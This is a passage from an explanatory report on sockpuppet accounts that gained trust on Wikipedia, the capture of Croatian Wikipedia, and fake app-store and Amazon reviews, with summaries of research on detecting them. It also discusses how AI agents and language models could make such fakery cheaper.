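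That cluster also shows the method's weakness, because honest editors update army sizes too, and their edits will mean much the same thing. Similarity of meaning is better evidence that people share a cause than that one person controls their accounts. ISD sensibly proposes using extreme similarity to pick out accounts for closer examination.

### AI-written edits and AI agents

A volunteer-written essay on Wikipedia about sock farming describes operators who create accounts in batches, build up a history of harmless edits on each, and keep the accounts for later use or sale. It notes that machine learning has made the middle stage easier to automate. The 183 Woodard accounts went through a similar stage, making dozens of small edits each. An AI agent could make such edits at little cost and with more variety. It could also write each account's messages in a different style. Raszewski and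 De Kock haven't tested their program against text that a language model has written or disguised.

Wikipedia's rules on AI focus more on text than on accounts. Since August 2025, administrators on the English edition have been able to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs of unchecked chatbot output, such as invented references or remarks addressed to the chatbot's user. In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite article content, with narrow exceptions for copyediting and translation.

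AI agents that edit by themselves also fall under the much older rules for bots. The operator must say what the bot will do and get approval from other editors, normally after a trial, and an administrator can block a bot that runs without approval. Those rules work for operators who identify their agents, but someone running a hidden paid network would not apply for approval. Volunteers would have to find the accounts through their connections and edits, as they did with Orangemoody.

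## Sockpuppets in positions of trust on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers who can block other users, delete articles, lock pages against editing and read deleted pages. They also close many of the discussions about whether to delete an article. Most use pseudonyms, and the English edition doesn't ask them to prove who they are.

To get these privileges, a candidate usually goes through a "request for adminship", a public discussion that normally lasts a week. Candidates can nominate themselves, or an established editor can nominate them. Other editors ask questions and say whether they support or oppose the candidate. These voters have little evidence besides the account's record, so a patient operator can build a record to win their support, as at least one has done twice.

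### Wifione

Volunteers had caught the operator of the Wifione account before it became an administrator account. The operator's oldest known account dated from 2006, and a CheckUser search in 2008 revealed dozens of sockpuppets. Wifione appeared in 2009 and became an administrator in 2010 (Bri and JPxG, 2023, *Admin bewilderingly unmasks self as sockpuppet of other admin*).

The account earned trust by volunteering for tedious work, praising the project and staying polite, according to Newsweek. Andreas Kolbe, an experienced editor, told the magazine that administrators have a "huge advantage" because other editors assume they are "good guys".

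Wifione's main interest was the Indian Institute of Planning and Management, an unaccredited business school that charged up to $15,000 for a course. When journalists published critical investigations of the school, Wifione removed links to them from its Wikipedia article. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that rules on Wikipedia's most serious disputes, examined the account's edits in early 2015. Scroll.in reported that the committee found Wifione had repeatedly added praise and removed criticism on the pages about the school and its dean, and had done the reverse on pages about two competitors.

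The edits probably harmed students. In September 2014 the High Court of Delhi ruled that the school had made misleading promises and was not accredited to confer degrees. Mahesh Peri, who published many of the investigations, told Newsweek that Wikipedia had "messed up perhaps 15,000 students' lives". That number looks like a guess, and Peri had fought the school in court, but he also pointed out that poor students from rural areas often had no other source to check.

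Each removal could look like routine tidying. Roger Davies, a former member of the committee, told Newsweek that the pattern was visible only in an "aggregate view, taken over many years". Half a dozen editors put together that view for the committee. Wifione replied with a 5,000-word rebuttal and proposed sanctions against several of the accusers, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2015).

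Wifione's administrator status could also have softened the punishment. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2015) describes the arbitrators' discussion of the "Super Mario Problem", in which an administrator may lose only the extra powers for conduct that would get an ordinary editor banned. The name refers to the video game character, who shrinks when hit and dies only if hit again. Wifione gave up the administrator powers before the ruling, and the committee banned the account anyway. The committee believed the operator had once run more than 60 sockpuppets, but nobody conclusively tied the account to the school.

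### Lourdes

By the end of 2015 the same person had a new account, which they renamed Lourdes in 2016. The account's first request for adminship failed in early 2017, but a second passed in 2018 by 207 to 3.

Voters can learn little from such a margin, because honest candidates get similar ones. The editor Ganesha811, for example, became an administrator in November 2023 with 99% support.

Lourdes took 2,282 administrator actions in all, though the account did little else from 2020 to 2022. Its downfall began on 1 November 2023, when an editor called Beeblebrox asked the Arbitration Committee to examine how Lourdes had pressed people to change their votes on another candidate for administrator. In one message, Lourdes reminded a voter of having acted, as an administrator, on that person's past complaints, and asked them to reconsider "on the basis of that connect and support that I gave you".

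Within about a day, Lourdes confessed to being Wifione and blocked the Lourdes account. The complaint had been about pressure on voters, and the confession astonished other editors. It's unclear whether anyone would otherwise have linked the two accounts. The arbitrators then declined the case as pointless, so there was no full hearing to test the confession or establish what else the operator had done.

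The operator had also invented a private life for Lourdes. The Signpost (2023) linked to a detailed Spanish article on how the operator had spent years posing as the singer Russian Red. The operator confessed to misleading Beeblebrox about this supposed identity and leaking it on an outside forum, which hid the posts to protect Lourdes's privacy. Honest editors who believed the story had a decent reason not to ask further questions.

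Before Lourdes, Sam Blacketer had also reached a senior position with a hidden past. The Signpost reported that Blacketer resigned from the Arbitration Committee in 2009 after its other members learned of an undisclosed account Blacketer had used before joining.

### Eostrix

In October 2021, a sockpuppet account called Eostrix came within days of becoming an administrator. The account was two years old and had made 22,000 edits. It had checked new articles, reported vandals and helped investigate other sockpuppets. The archived discussion, Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), shows that the operator prepared carefully. One of the nominators had advised Eostrix early that year to get more experience, and Eostrix did so. When accepting the nomination, the operator falsely wrote, "I have not registered any additional accounts on Wikipedia."

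In less than three days, 123 editors supported the request and one opposed it. About 20 of the supporters cited the nominators' good judgement, and several of those said they had never come across Eostrix. Two respected editors had made a mistake and many others then repeated it, which is a milder form of the problem with vouching that Douceur warned about.

The one opponent thought that Eostrix had created too few articles. TrangaBellam, who stayed neutral, was uneasy about promoting someone who had apparently never been in a real dispute over an article's content. Another editor answered that "Bland editors are what are wanted for administrators." Being bland helps a sockpuppet operator avoid attention, but many honest people also have good reason to be bland.

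The Arbitration Committee blocked Eostrix, a candidate for adminship, as a sockpuppet of Icewhiz, an editor whom the Wikimedia Foundation had banned. The committee was not unanimous, according to Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded*. Beeblebrox, who later brought the complaint against Lourdes, credited one member who had "doggedly pursued" the suspicion for some time before the election made it urgent.

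The committee kept its evidence largely private, which makes the decision hard to assess from outside. Members of a discussion forum said Eostrix and Icewhiz both wrote "all be it" for "albeit". A shared rare mistake is evidence, but people who search two long records for similarities after an accusation will usually find some. The Signpost emailed Icewhiz, who would neither confirm nor deny the allegation. The reply resembled emails Icewhiz had sent the newspaper in 2019, which suggests Icewhiz wrote it but does not show who ran Eostrix. A new account on the forum claimed to be Eostrix and denied being a sockpuppet.

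Few editors questioned the block. They trusted the committee's reputation, much as the voters had trusted the nominators' reputations. One reader of the Signpost pointed out that secrecy has a practical justification, because telling Icewhiz about the mistake would help Icewhiz avoid it next time.

### Would checking every candidate help?

After the block, several editors suggested routinely running CheckUser on all candidates. Others objected to searching the technical records of people nobody suspected, until someone pointed out that stewards already use the same data to verify election results. The opponents then argued on practical grounds that CheckUser would not have exposed Eostrix and that it doesn't help without earlier evidence of sockpuppetry.

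The second argument is about base rates. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is a banned user's sockpuppet, and that a check flags half of the sockpuppets and 2% of the honest candidates, perhaps because they share a mobile network with a banned user. Among 1,000 candidates, the check would flag 5 of the 10 sockpuppets and about 20 of the 990 honest people, so only about 20% of those flagged would be sockpuppets. Investigators who already have a reason to suspect someone start from much better odds.

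These numbers are invented, and a cautious committee could treat a match as a reason to look further. But the old account's records may no longer exist. The CheckUser records on Wifione would have expired by the time the Lourdes account appeared in late 2015, so unless someone had kept notes from the old case, anyone checking Lourdes would have had no Wifione data to compare it with.

### What it cost to earn the trust

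Readers of the Signpost's article on Eostrix tried to estimate how much time the operator had spent. John Broughton allowed two minutes for each of the 22,000 edits, which comes to more than 700 hours, or about seven hours a week for two years. Broughton called this estimate conservative.

Another editor, Onceinawhile, replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles, and that Eostrix had made 84% of those with automated tools. That left 1,429 ordinary article edits, which would take 48 hours at two minutes each, or less than half an hour a week.

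The lower estimate is too low because it excludes the time spent on some 13,500 edits outside articles, including the reports and deletion arguments that voters had praised. At two minutes each, those edits would add 450 hours, for a total of roughly 500. Many of them were probably also quick, tool-assisted edits, so the true figure may be a few hundred hours.

At $10 an hour, 500 hours of work would cost $5,000. That expense would matter much less to a business with something to hide than to a hobbyist with a grudge. The school Wifione favoured had revenues of about $39 million, according to financial documents from 2010 that Newsweek cites.

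Operators also have to wait, and it's harder to pay someone to shorten the wait. Wifione took about a year to become an administrator, and Lourdes took more than two. Eostrix had spent two years preparing. Even if an AI agent made the edits, voters would still want an account that had existed for a while. The wait is less of an obstacle to someone who prepares several accounts at once.

### How a group held the Croatian Wikipedia

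Wifione and Lourdes were each one administrator among hundreds. A group of administrators took over the whole Croatian edition, which is much smaller, with an average of 181 active editors a month since 2016.

In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an anonymous outside expert's assessment of the case. The expert concluded that the group had de facto control from 2011 to 2020 and seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The group rewrote history to suit the Croatian far right, including by claiming that Hitler invaded Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's wartime fascist regime, called it a "collection and labor camp".

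Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people to find out how this happened. The founding editors became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation took over. For a while, one of its leaders was practically the only active bureaucrat, the rank that can appoint and remove administrators. A second leader coordinated the group in private chats and, in one interviewee's words, "installed a bunch of friendly admins". This leader also installed two CheckUsers, one of whom later fabricated data to try to clear a member of the group.

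The administrators commonly used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections. According to a summary of the research quoted in The Signpost, the fake accounts also gave "the appearance of grassroots support" for the group's policies. Serbian Wikipedia made vote rigging harder by requiring voters to have been active for at least three months and to have made a certain number of recent edits.

Croatian editors who objected had little recourse. Even in June 2021, the site's page about administrators gave no procedure for removing one, and the site had no written policy on when an administrator could block someone. One editor who pointed out the far-right bias was blocked for hate speech.

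Sockpuppets helped the group, but its power came mainly from real people who appointed and protected one another. It was a ring of friends, like some of those on Stack Overflow, but with much stronger privileges. CheckUser couldn't expose the ring while its members controlled the tool locally.

Editors had complained since about 2007, and the press had covered the problem since 2010, but volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects did not ban Kubura, the leading administrator, until November 2020. According to one participant, Kubura had an "army of socks". The Foundation's assessment, as summarised in *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), recommended that the Croatian community rebuild its local rules, choose administrators jointly with the closely related Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, and consider merging with them. It also warned that the banned administrators might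 return under new names.

Croatian Wikipedia has recovered at least partly. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues, "You can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia." Its new administrators had adopted basic rules on their own conduct by July 2022, although a blocking policy was still a proposal that October.

The researchers also asked why Serbian Wikipedia, which faced similar pressures, seemed to have escaped. One of its founders recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator. The researchers argue that this gave the site politically mixed leaders who could restrain one another, although it also seems to make it easy for sockpuppets to become administrators. Written limits on administrators' powers helped too. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a comparison of two sites and interviews with people involved, only four of whom worked mainly on the Serbian one.

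On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six administrators and very active editors of Serbian Wikipedia from all its projects, without giving public reasons. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) think that long-running complaints about nationalist bias probably influenced the decision. However, an experienced Serbian editor told them that the six had no apparent connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government. If so, the case differs from the one on Croatian Wikipedia.

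A shortage of volunteers makes small groups more powerful. Serbian Wikipedia has 10 active administrators for more than 704,000 articles. Even the English edition had 411 in April 2026, a record low. Several of Eostrix's supporters had cited the need for more administrators as a reason to vote yes.

### Does the useful work make up for it?

Some editors were relaxed about the Eostrix case. If an operator has to make thousands of useful edits over several years and then gets caught, Ganesha811 asked, "who's really getting played here, us or them?" Another reader thought it "a bit histrionic" to treat a sockpuppet administrator as a disaster for Wikipedia.

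Eostrix wrote about two-thirds of a well-regarded article on a mining disaster in Myanmar, and readers still benefit from it. Eostrix also never got an administrator's powers, so the site kept the work and avoided the main risk. Onceinawhile countered that the work was trivial next to the time volunteers had spent identifying the operator and dealing with the aftermath. Nobody in that exchange measured the volunteers' time, but a fairly small group could have spent 48 hours, or even 500, between them.

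It can also be hard to tell whether the work is useful. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes a woman who wrote over 200 articles of invented history on Chinese Wikipedia. They ran to millions of words, and nobody noticed the fabrication for more than ten years.

Wifione's helpful edits did not make up for the harmful ones. They led other editors to presume good faith, which protected Wifione's edits about the business school, and they did not help students who had paid thousands of dollars for a worthless degree.

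Lourdes is harder to judge, because Bri and JPxG describe the account as a "productive administrator" for years and could not work out what the operator wanted. Its 2,282 administrative actions may have been mostly sound, and the pressure on voters in 2023 may have been the worst thing the account did. But the community had already banned the operator for abusing the same powers, and the 207 people who voted to make Lourdes an administrator had no way of knowing that.

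## Fake installs and reviews in app stores

In app stores, people fake the reputation of a product rather than that of the account promoting it. Apple and Google keep their ranking formulas secret, but an app's installs, number of reviews and average rating all strongly affect its place in search results. Developers want to be among the top five results for the words their customers type. They face a lot of competition, and buying a few hundred reviews is cheap compared with what the industry spends on advertising. *Erasing Labor with Labor* (2022) reports over 2.89 million apps on Google Play and puts advertising spending on app installs at $96.4 billion for 2021.

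Ratings also affect whether people install an app once they have found it. *RacketStore* (2021), by Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues, cites estimates that 80% of people check ratings and reviews before installing, and that one extra star can raise the share of visitors who install by up to 280%. Those installs then push the app further up the results.

### What fake reviews do to an app's rank

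In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied every app that reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019, a total of 40,570 apps with 58 million reviews. Apple had filtered out about 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classed 86% of those as manipulated.

When the number of fake five-star reviews doubled, an app rose about 82 places within a week. Even a doubling of fake one-star reviews coincided with a rise of about 68 places. The researchers think readers recognise fake complaints more easily than fake praise and ignore them, while the extra reviews still make the app more visible. The rises could also have other explanations, since a developer who buys reviews may buy installs in the same week, and rivals may post fake complaints about apps that are already rising.

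The effect of the fake reviews turned negative after about a month as Apple removed them, though the rankings could take up to six months to recover fully. Fake reviews had less effect on paid apps, probably because people read more carefully before spending money.

### The people who sell reviews

To review an app on Google Play, a person needs a Google account, a device registered to that account, and the app itself. These requirements are a form of proof of interaction, like a completed auction on eBay, and they make a fake review harder to produce than a fake upvote. Developers who want fake reviews therefore hire people who already have the accounts and phones.

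Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 of these workers for *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play* (2019). They invited 560, mostly through freelancing sites and Facebook groups, and accepted only people who claimed at least 100 accounts, 100 completed jobs and a year's experience. All 18 were men under 30, and all but one lived in Bangladesh or India. The workers charged between $0.50 and $6 a review, averaging $2.16.

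Five of the workers operated alone. The rest belonged to teams of ten or more, some of which had offices, managers and salaried staff. One team of 13 claimed to control 80,000 accounts. One worker ran a phone repair shop and posted reviews from phones that customers had left there. Clients usually wanted screenshots as proof, and one team offered free replacements if Google deleted a review within the first few days.

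People who sell fake reviews may well exaggerate, so the researchers also collected data from 39 other workers, who revealed 1,164 accounts. These accounts had posted 21,767 reviews of 6,362 apps. About 96% of the reviews gave four or five stars, and 63% had ten words or fewer. By May 2019, only 10.3% of the accounts had disappeared from Google Play. Most workers had lost no accounts, though one had lost 36 of 47. The workers chose which accounts to reveal, so the rate of loss across all their accounts could be quite different.

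Google required reviewers to install an app before reviewing it, but some interviewees said they could post a review without completing the installation. Rahman and colleagues tested this and found that it worked. Workers could also post a separate review from each account signed in to a phone. The researchers recommended that Google accept only one review per phone for each download. They also suggested that Google keep showing a deleted review to the worker who wrote it and the developer who paid for it, so that neither would realise it had been deleted.

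### FairPlay and the link with malware

Because accounts take effort to set up, workers reuse them across many jobs. *FairPlay* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that looks for this reuse. The paper's data cover 87,223 newly released Google Play apps between October 2014 and May 2015, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

For each app, FairPlay links pairs of reviewers and counts how many apps both have reviewed. It then looks for groups who posted within a few days of one another and have a lot of apps in common. The measure is

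ρ = Σ w(e) / [n(n − 1)/2],

where *n* is the number of reviewers in the group and w(e) is the number of apps that a given pair has in common. The bottom of the fraction is the number of possible pairs, so ρ is the average overlap per pair. The program picks out groups with an average of at least 3. One weather app had a group of 37 reviewers in which every pair shared at least 115 apps.

FairPlay combines this with other clues, such as sudden bursts of praise, complaints in apparently genuine reviews, and increases in the permissions an app requests. The researchers trained it on 201 apps that known fraud accounts had reviewed and 200 apps from reputable developers. FairPlay told the two groups apart about 97% of the time.

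They then ran the trained program on 212 apps that at least three antivirus tools had flagged as malicious. It classified between 61% and 76% of them as ranking fraud, depending on the learning algorithm. The algorithm that gave 72% for the malicious apps flagged 372 (23%) of 1,600 apps from eight popular categories. By this measure, ranking fraud was about three times as common among the malicious apps.

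An overlap between malware and fake reviews makes sense, because a malicious app can't do much harm until people install it. But the size of the overlap is uncertain. FairPlay was trained on examples of honest apps from well-known developers such as NBC and PBS, so it may have misclassified some obscure developers' apps as fraudulent. It also used app permissions to classify apps, and malware may request many permissions whether or not anyone has bought reviews for it.

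The researchers also noticed apps that pestered users for positive reviews. One reviewer wrote, "I only rated it because i didn't want it to pop up". In a sample of 3,000 reviews containing words such as "rate" and "ads", they identified 48 apps with at least two such complaints. These reviews came from real people who had installed the app, so proof of interaction would not have exposed them.

### Why ordinary accounts are harder to catch

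FairPlay's method works best against organised workers with many accounts on few phones. One of the 18 interviewees claimed 15,000 accounts on 300 phones. Accounts reused on this scale tend to act in lockstep. Of the 39 workers who shared their accounts, 25 had used at least half of them to review the same sets of apps. One had used nearly all of 15 accounts on 40 apps, mostly in the same order.

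Half of the interviewees said they belonged to or organised groups of another kind, made up of what the researchers call "organic" workers. These workers promote apps from the account and phone they use every day. One interviewee's company claimed it could call on 15,000 of them through WhatsApp and Facebook groups.

An organic worker's account belongs to a real person, who may have had it for years and written honest reviews of other apps alongside the paid ones. Different people can take each job, so the same group of accounts need not appear together twice. Identity checks and limits on accounts per phone wouldn't help much, just as they wouldn't stop a voting ring of real friends.

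### What the workers' phones revealed

Even organic workers usually have no real interest in the apps they promote. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether this shows in how the workers use their phones. The researchers built a monitoring app called RacketStore and, with the owners' consent, collected data from 803 Android phones between October 2019 and April 2020. Workers from Facebook promotion groups controlled 580 of the phones, and ordinary users recruited through Instagram advertisements used the other 223. Every five seconds the app recorded what was on the screen, and every two minutes it checked which accounts were signed in.

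Not every phone supplied every kind of data, but the differences were large.

| Measure | Workers' phones | Ordinary phones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gmail accounts (median) | 21 | 2 |
| Apps installed (average) | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Installed apps reviewed from the phone (average) | 40.5 | 0.7 |
| Total reviews posted from the phone's accounts (average) | 208.9 | 1.9 |
| New installs per day (average) | 15.9 | 3.9 |
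| Days from install to review (average) | 10.4 | 85.1 |

The workers had only slightly more apps than ordinary users, but they had reviewed about half of their apps, while most ordinary users had reviewed none. A third of the workers' reviews came within a day of installing the app. The 85-day figure for ordinary users is uncertain because it comes from just 35 reviews. Some workers also had many apps they had never opened or had forced to stop.

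Hernandez and colleagues used these differences to train two classifiers. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first classifier decides whether somebody installed an app to promote it or to use it. It scored 99.72%, which probably overstates how well it works. The researchers counted an app as promoted only if workers had advertised it for promotion, at least five workers' phones had it and no ordinary phone did. They counted an app as normal only if no worker's phone had it and it had at least 15,000 reviews. These rules excluded many difficult cases, such as a popular app that workers also use themselves.

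The second classifier detects phones that belong to workers. Tested on 178 workers' phones and 88 ordinary ones, it had a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 93.8%, for an F1 of 95.3%. On 123 of the workers' phones, or 69%, at least one app seemed to be there for personal use, and the researchers treat these phones as organic. That definition is generous, since a single train-ticket app would be enough for a phone to count. The other 55 phones seemed to be used only for promotion and typically had 31 Gmail accounts each.

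Still, the classifier seems to work on the mixed phones. Its recall of 93.8% means it missed about 11 of the 178. Even if all 11 were mixed phones, it would have caught about 91% of that group.

The classifier would be much less precise across a whole app store. It wrongly flagged 1.41% of ordinary phones. If one phone in 1,000 belonged to a worker, then among a million phones it would catch about 940 of the 1,000 workers' phones but also flag about 14,000 ordinary ones, so only 6% of the flagged phones would be workers'. The 1.41% is uncertain because it is based on just 88 ordinary phones. A store could reasonably use a flag to give a review less weight or look into it further, but it shouldn't close accounts based on a flag alone.

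The monitoring would also be intrusive, so the researchers propose running the classifiers on the phone, inside an app such as the Play Store, and reporting only suspicious activity to Google.

Workers would earn less if they faked normal use. They would have to wait longer before reviewing, spend time in each app, keep it installed and use fewer accounts per phone, so they could sell fewer reviews. Organic workers would also expose their own photos and messages to any malware they were promoting. An AI agent could do the waiting and tapping without wages, but it would still need phones, and each phone would produce fewer reviews.

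### What Apple and Google block

The stores have better data than outside researchers, and both publish yearly totals. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

- Apple rejected 1.1 billion fraudulent attempts to create customer accounts and deactivated another 40.4 million accounts for fraud and abuse.
- It processed more than 1.3 billion ratings and reviews and blocked close to 195 million of them, or about 15%, before they appeared.
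- It kept nearly 7,800 deceptive apps out of search results and about 11,500 out of the charts.

Google reported in February 2026 that it had blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews on Google Play in 2025, including some meant to lower an app's rating. It also said it had kept apps facing coordinated attacks from losing an average of half a star. It banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, but its report gives no total for reviewers' accounts.

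These numbers don't show how many fakes got through. If all 195 million of the reviews Apple blocked were fake and it missed another 5 million, it caught 97.5% of the fakes. If it missed 195 million, it caught half, and the published figure would be the same. Neither company reports how many honest reviews it blocked by mistake.

Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Google stopped 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from reaching the store in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *Google says its AI systems helped deter Play Store malware in 2025*, the company takes the drop as a sign that its defences deter bad developers. That may be right, but the number would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting bad apps. heise online points to 77 apps found on Google Play in August 2025 that contained banking Trojans, malware that steals banking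 details, and had been installed 19 million times.

Outsiders have found some of the reviews that the stores missed. When Hernandez and colleagues wrote their paper, Google Play was still showing 217,041 reviews from accounts on the workers' phones, although some may have been honest. The consumer group Which? found suspicious reviews on 15% of the games and 17% of the health and fitness apps it checked in Apple's store, and on 22% and 25% of those it checked in Google Play. Which? didn't have the stores' internal records, so it couldn't be sure that the reviews were fake.

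### AI-written app reviews

The most direct evidence on AI-written app reviews comes from DoubleVerify, a company that sells protection against advertising fraud. Its *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (2025) reports that the company's researchers found more than three times as many apps with such reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers had found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps on phones and internet-connected televisions. This fits FairPlay's older finding that malware and faked popularity often occur together.

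DoubleVerify concluded that half the reviews of one streaming app were fake. Supposedly different people wrote in the same style, and some capitalised the first letter of every word. One gave five stars with the comment "not quite there yet". Elsewhere, reviewers pasted in a chatbot's apology that it was only an AI language model. Careless operators leave clues like these, so the company probably missed better-written fakes. Some of the growth may also reflect a more thorough search. DoubleVerify benefits commercially when advertisers worry about fraud.

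Research on other kinds of reviews suggests that text alone will not reliably show whether an app review is fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) compared 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 written by a language model. According to its subtitle, neither humans nor machines could tell them apart. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026), Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach trained a detector on AI-generated reviews of businesses. It achieved an F1 of 99.98% on text like its training data, but did worse on a separate collection of film reviews, news and Reddit posts.

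AI writing may change this trade less than expected, because writing the reviews was always a small part of the cost. The workers in the 2019 study often wrote just "good" or "nice app", and Gu and colleagues found that fake praise already resembled real praise in 2018–2019, well before ChatGPT. Two of the interviewees said they paid the people who posted reviews $0.40 each, a small part of the average price of $2.16. A language model can write long, varied reviews for almost nothing, but the seller still needs an account and a phone to post them from.

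## Bought reviews on Amazon

On Amazon, the most convincing fake reviews come from people who bought the product, because Amazon marks their reviews as "verified purchases". A purchase is stronger proof of interaction than installing a free app. Sellers who want fake praise therefore pay real customers to order the product and post a five-star review.

### The market in Facebook groups

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied the trade in Amazon reviews in private Facebook groups. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups on any given day. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day, or about 13,000 requests a day in total, though some were probably repeats.

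A seller posted pictures of a product and asked for reviewers. An interested member messaged the seller privately, bought the product on Amazon and posted a five-star review. The seller then refunded the price, the sales tax and PayPal's fee through PayPal, and sometimes added a commission. Reviewers got their money back only after the review had appeared, so they had reason to write something that would get past Amazon's filters.

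Some sellers openly offer discounts or free products for reviews that disclose the deal and don't have to be positive. In the Facebook trade, however, reviewers hid the payment and had to give five stars.

He et al. saw no seller buying bad reviews of a competitor. To do that, a seller would have to pay the full price of the competitor's product, and any customers the competitor lost might go to a third company.

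He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) concluded in *The Market for Fake Reviews* that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews. They found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, particularly for young products. A good product that nobody has heard of could also, in principle, use bought reviews to get its first customers.

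### Why the Facebook posts were so useful

Researchers need known fakes to train a program to recognise fake reviews, and these are hard to get. Some have asked volunteers to write fake reviews in a laboratory, but those may not resemble reviews written for money. Others have used reviews that a site had already filtered out, which teaches the program to find the fakes the site can already catch. The studies of Stack Overflow and Wikipedia had the same problem, because they relied on accounts those sites had punished.

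In the Facebook groups, He and colleagues watched sellers post requests for fake reviews. Every week from October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants randomly sampled products from these posts, collecting about 1,500 in total. For comparison, the researchers chose 2,714 competing products that appeared most often in the same Amazon search results around the time of the first Facebook post.

The labels are much better than earlier ones, but only for the products whose sellers bought reviews. Some sellers of the 2,714 competing products may also have bought reviews, in a group the assistants didn't visit or a post they didn't sample. If the program flagged one of these products, the test would count a correct answer as a false positive. The labels also apply to products rather than reviews, so they don't show which of a product's five-star reviews the seller paid for.

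### Linking products that share reviewers

The method is similar to the search for voting rings on Stack Overflow, except that the network consists of products instead of users. It links two products if at least one person has reviewed both, then calculates four numbers for each product.

- **Degree** is the total number of reviewers that the product has in common with other products.
- **The clustering coefficient** is the share of pairs of the product's neighbours that also have a reviewer in common. If a product has *k* neighbours and *e* links among them, the coefficient is 2*e*/[*k*(*k* − 1)]. With five neighbours there are ten possible pairs, so eight links would give 0.8.
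- **Eigenvector centrality** is high when a product's neighbours also have high scores. The standard formula is x_i = (1/λ) Σ A_ij x_j, where A_ij is the strength of the link between products *i* and *j*, and λ is a constant that makes all the scores fit together.
- **PageRank** also depends on the neighbours' scores, but divides each neighbour's score by its number of neighbours. A link to a product that is connected to everything therefore counts for less.

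Two ordinary products seldom share many reviewers, because their reviews come from millions of scattered customers. Sellers in the Facebook groups all recruit from the same members, so their products share reviewers, which raises both the clustering coefficient and the centrality. These two measures were by far the most useful to the program.

Clustering alone can make honestly reviewed products look suspicious. If one enthusiast reviews ten obscure kitchen gadgets, all ten are linked to one another, and if they share no other reviewers with any product, each gets the maximum clustering coefficient of 1. Centrality helps because this isolated group is far from the busy part of the network where the paid reviewers are.

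### How the network compared with other evidence

Sherry He and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this with different kinds of evidence. The metadata included the number of reviews, the average rating and the gaps between reviews. The text data were the 1,000 most distinctive words, and the image data measured how similar the photographs were.

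The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen product that bought reviews a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen competitor. Guessing would give an AUC of .500.

| Evidence | AUC | Share of buying products caught | Share of competitors correctly cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network | .890 | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Metadata | .874 | 74.8% | 85.8% |
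| Text | .857 | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | .592 | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| All of these | .932 | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The network did best of the four separate kinds of evidence, but its small lead of .016 over the metadata could be chance, since the test covered only around 840 products. A version that used only two network measures, clustering and eigenvector centrality, had an AUC of .879, about the same as the whole set of metadata.

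Text cleared 92.9% of the competitors, more than any other method, although it caught only 56% of the products that had bought reviews. He and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the network as better than the other kinds of evidence on every measure of accuracy. The network also cleared fewer honest products than either text or metadata, so it produced more false positives. They argue that its high catch rate matters to a site that wants to avoid false positives, but the catch rate only measures how many of the products with bought reviews the program finds.

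### How many flagged products would be guilty?

The published rates imply that about 43% of the products in the test had bought reviews. Of the products the network model flagged, about 79% had them. That second share would be much smaller across a whole store, where bought reviews are less common than in the test.

Suppose that 5% of products buy reviews, and that a site runs the network model on 10,000 products. The model would flag about 400 of the 500 products that buy reviews (79.7%) and about 1,530 of the 9,500 that don't (16.1%). Only about 21% of the roughly 1,930 flagged products would have bought reviews.

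The text model would flag about 950 products, of which 29% would have bought reviews, and it would miss more than 200 of the 500 products that did. If 20% of products bought reviews, the network model's precision would rise to 55%. If a site raised the score at which it flags a product, it would wrongly flag fewer honest sellers but catch fewer who bought reviews.

With precision this low, banning every flagged seller would be unfair. He and colleagues also point out that bans would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors to get them banned. They recommend making suspected products less visible in search results, which would take away the profit from buying reviews. This seems better than a ban, but honest sellers who were wrongly flagged would still lose sales, so they would need a way to appeal.

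### A search through 65,000 products

Most sites don't have a list of products that bought reviews, so He and colleagues tried the method on an older, unlabeled dataset covering a whole category, Home & Kitchen. It contained about 65,000 products, 11 million reviews and 6.1 million reviewers.

The researchers used K-means, a standard method for grouping items with similar measurements, to divide the products into 20 clusters by their network features and metadata. Then they ran their trained classifier on every product. Two clusters contained only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the classifier flagged for bought reviews. In one of the two, it flagged 83% of the products.

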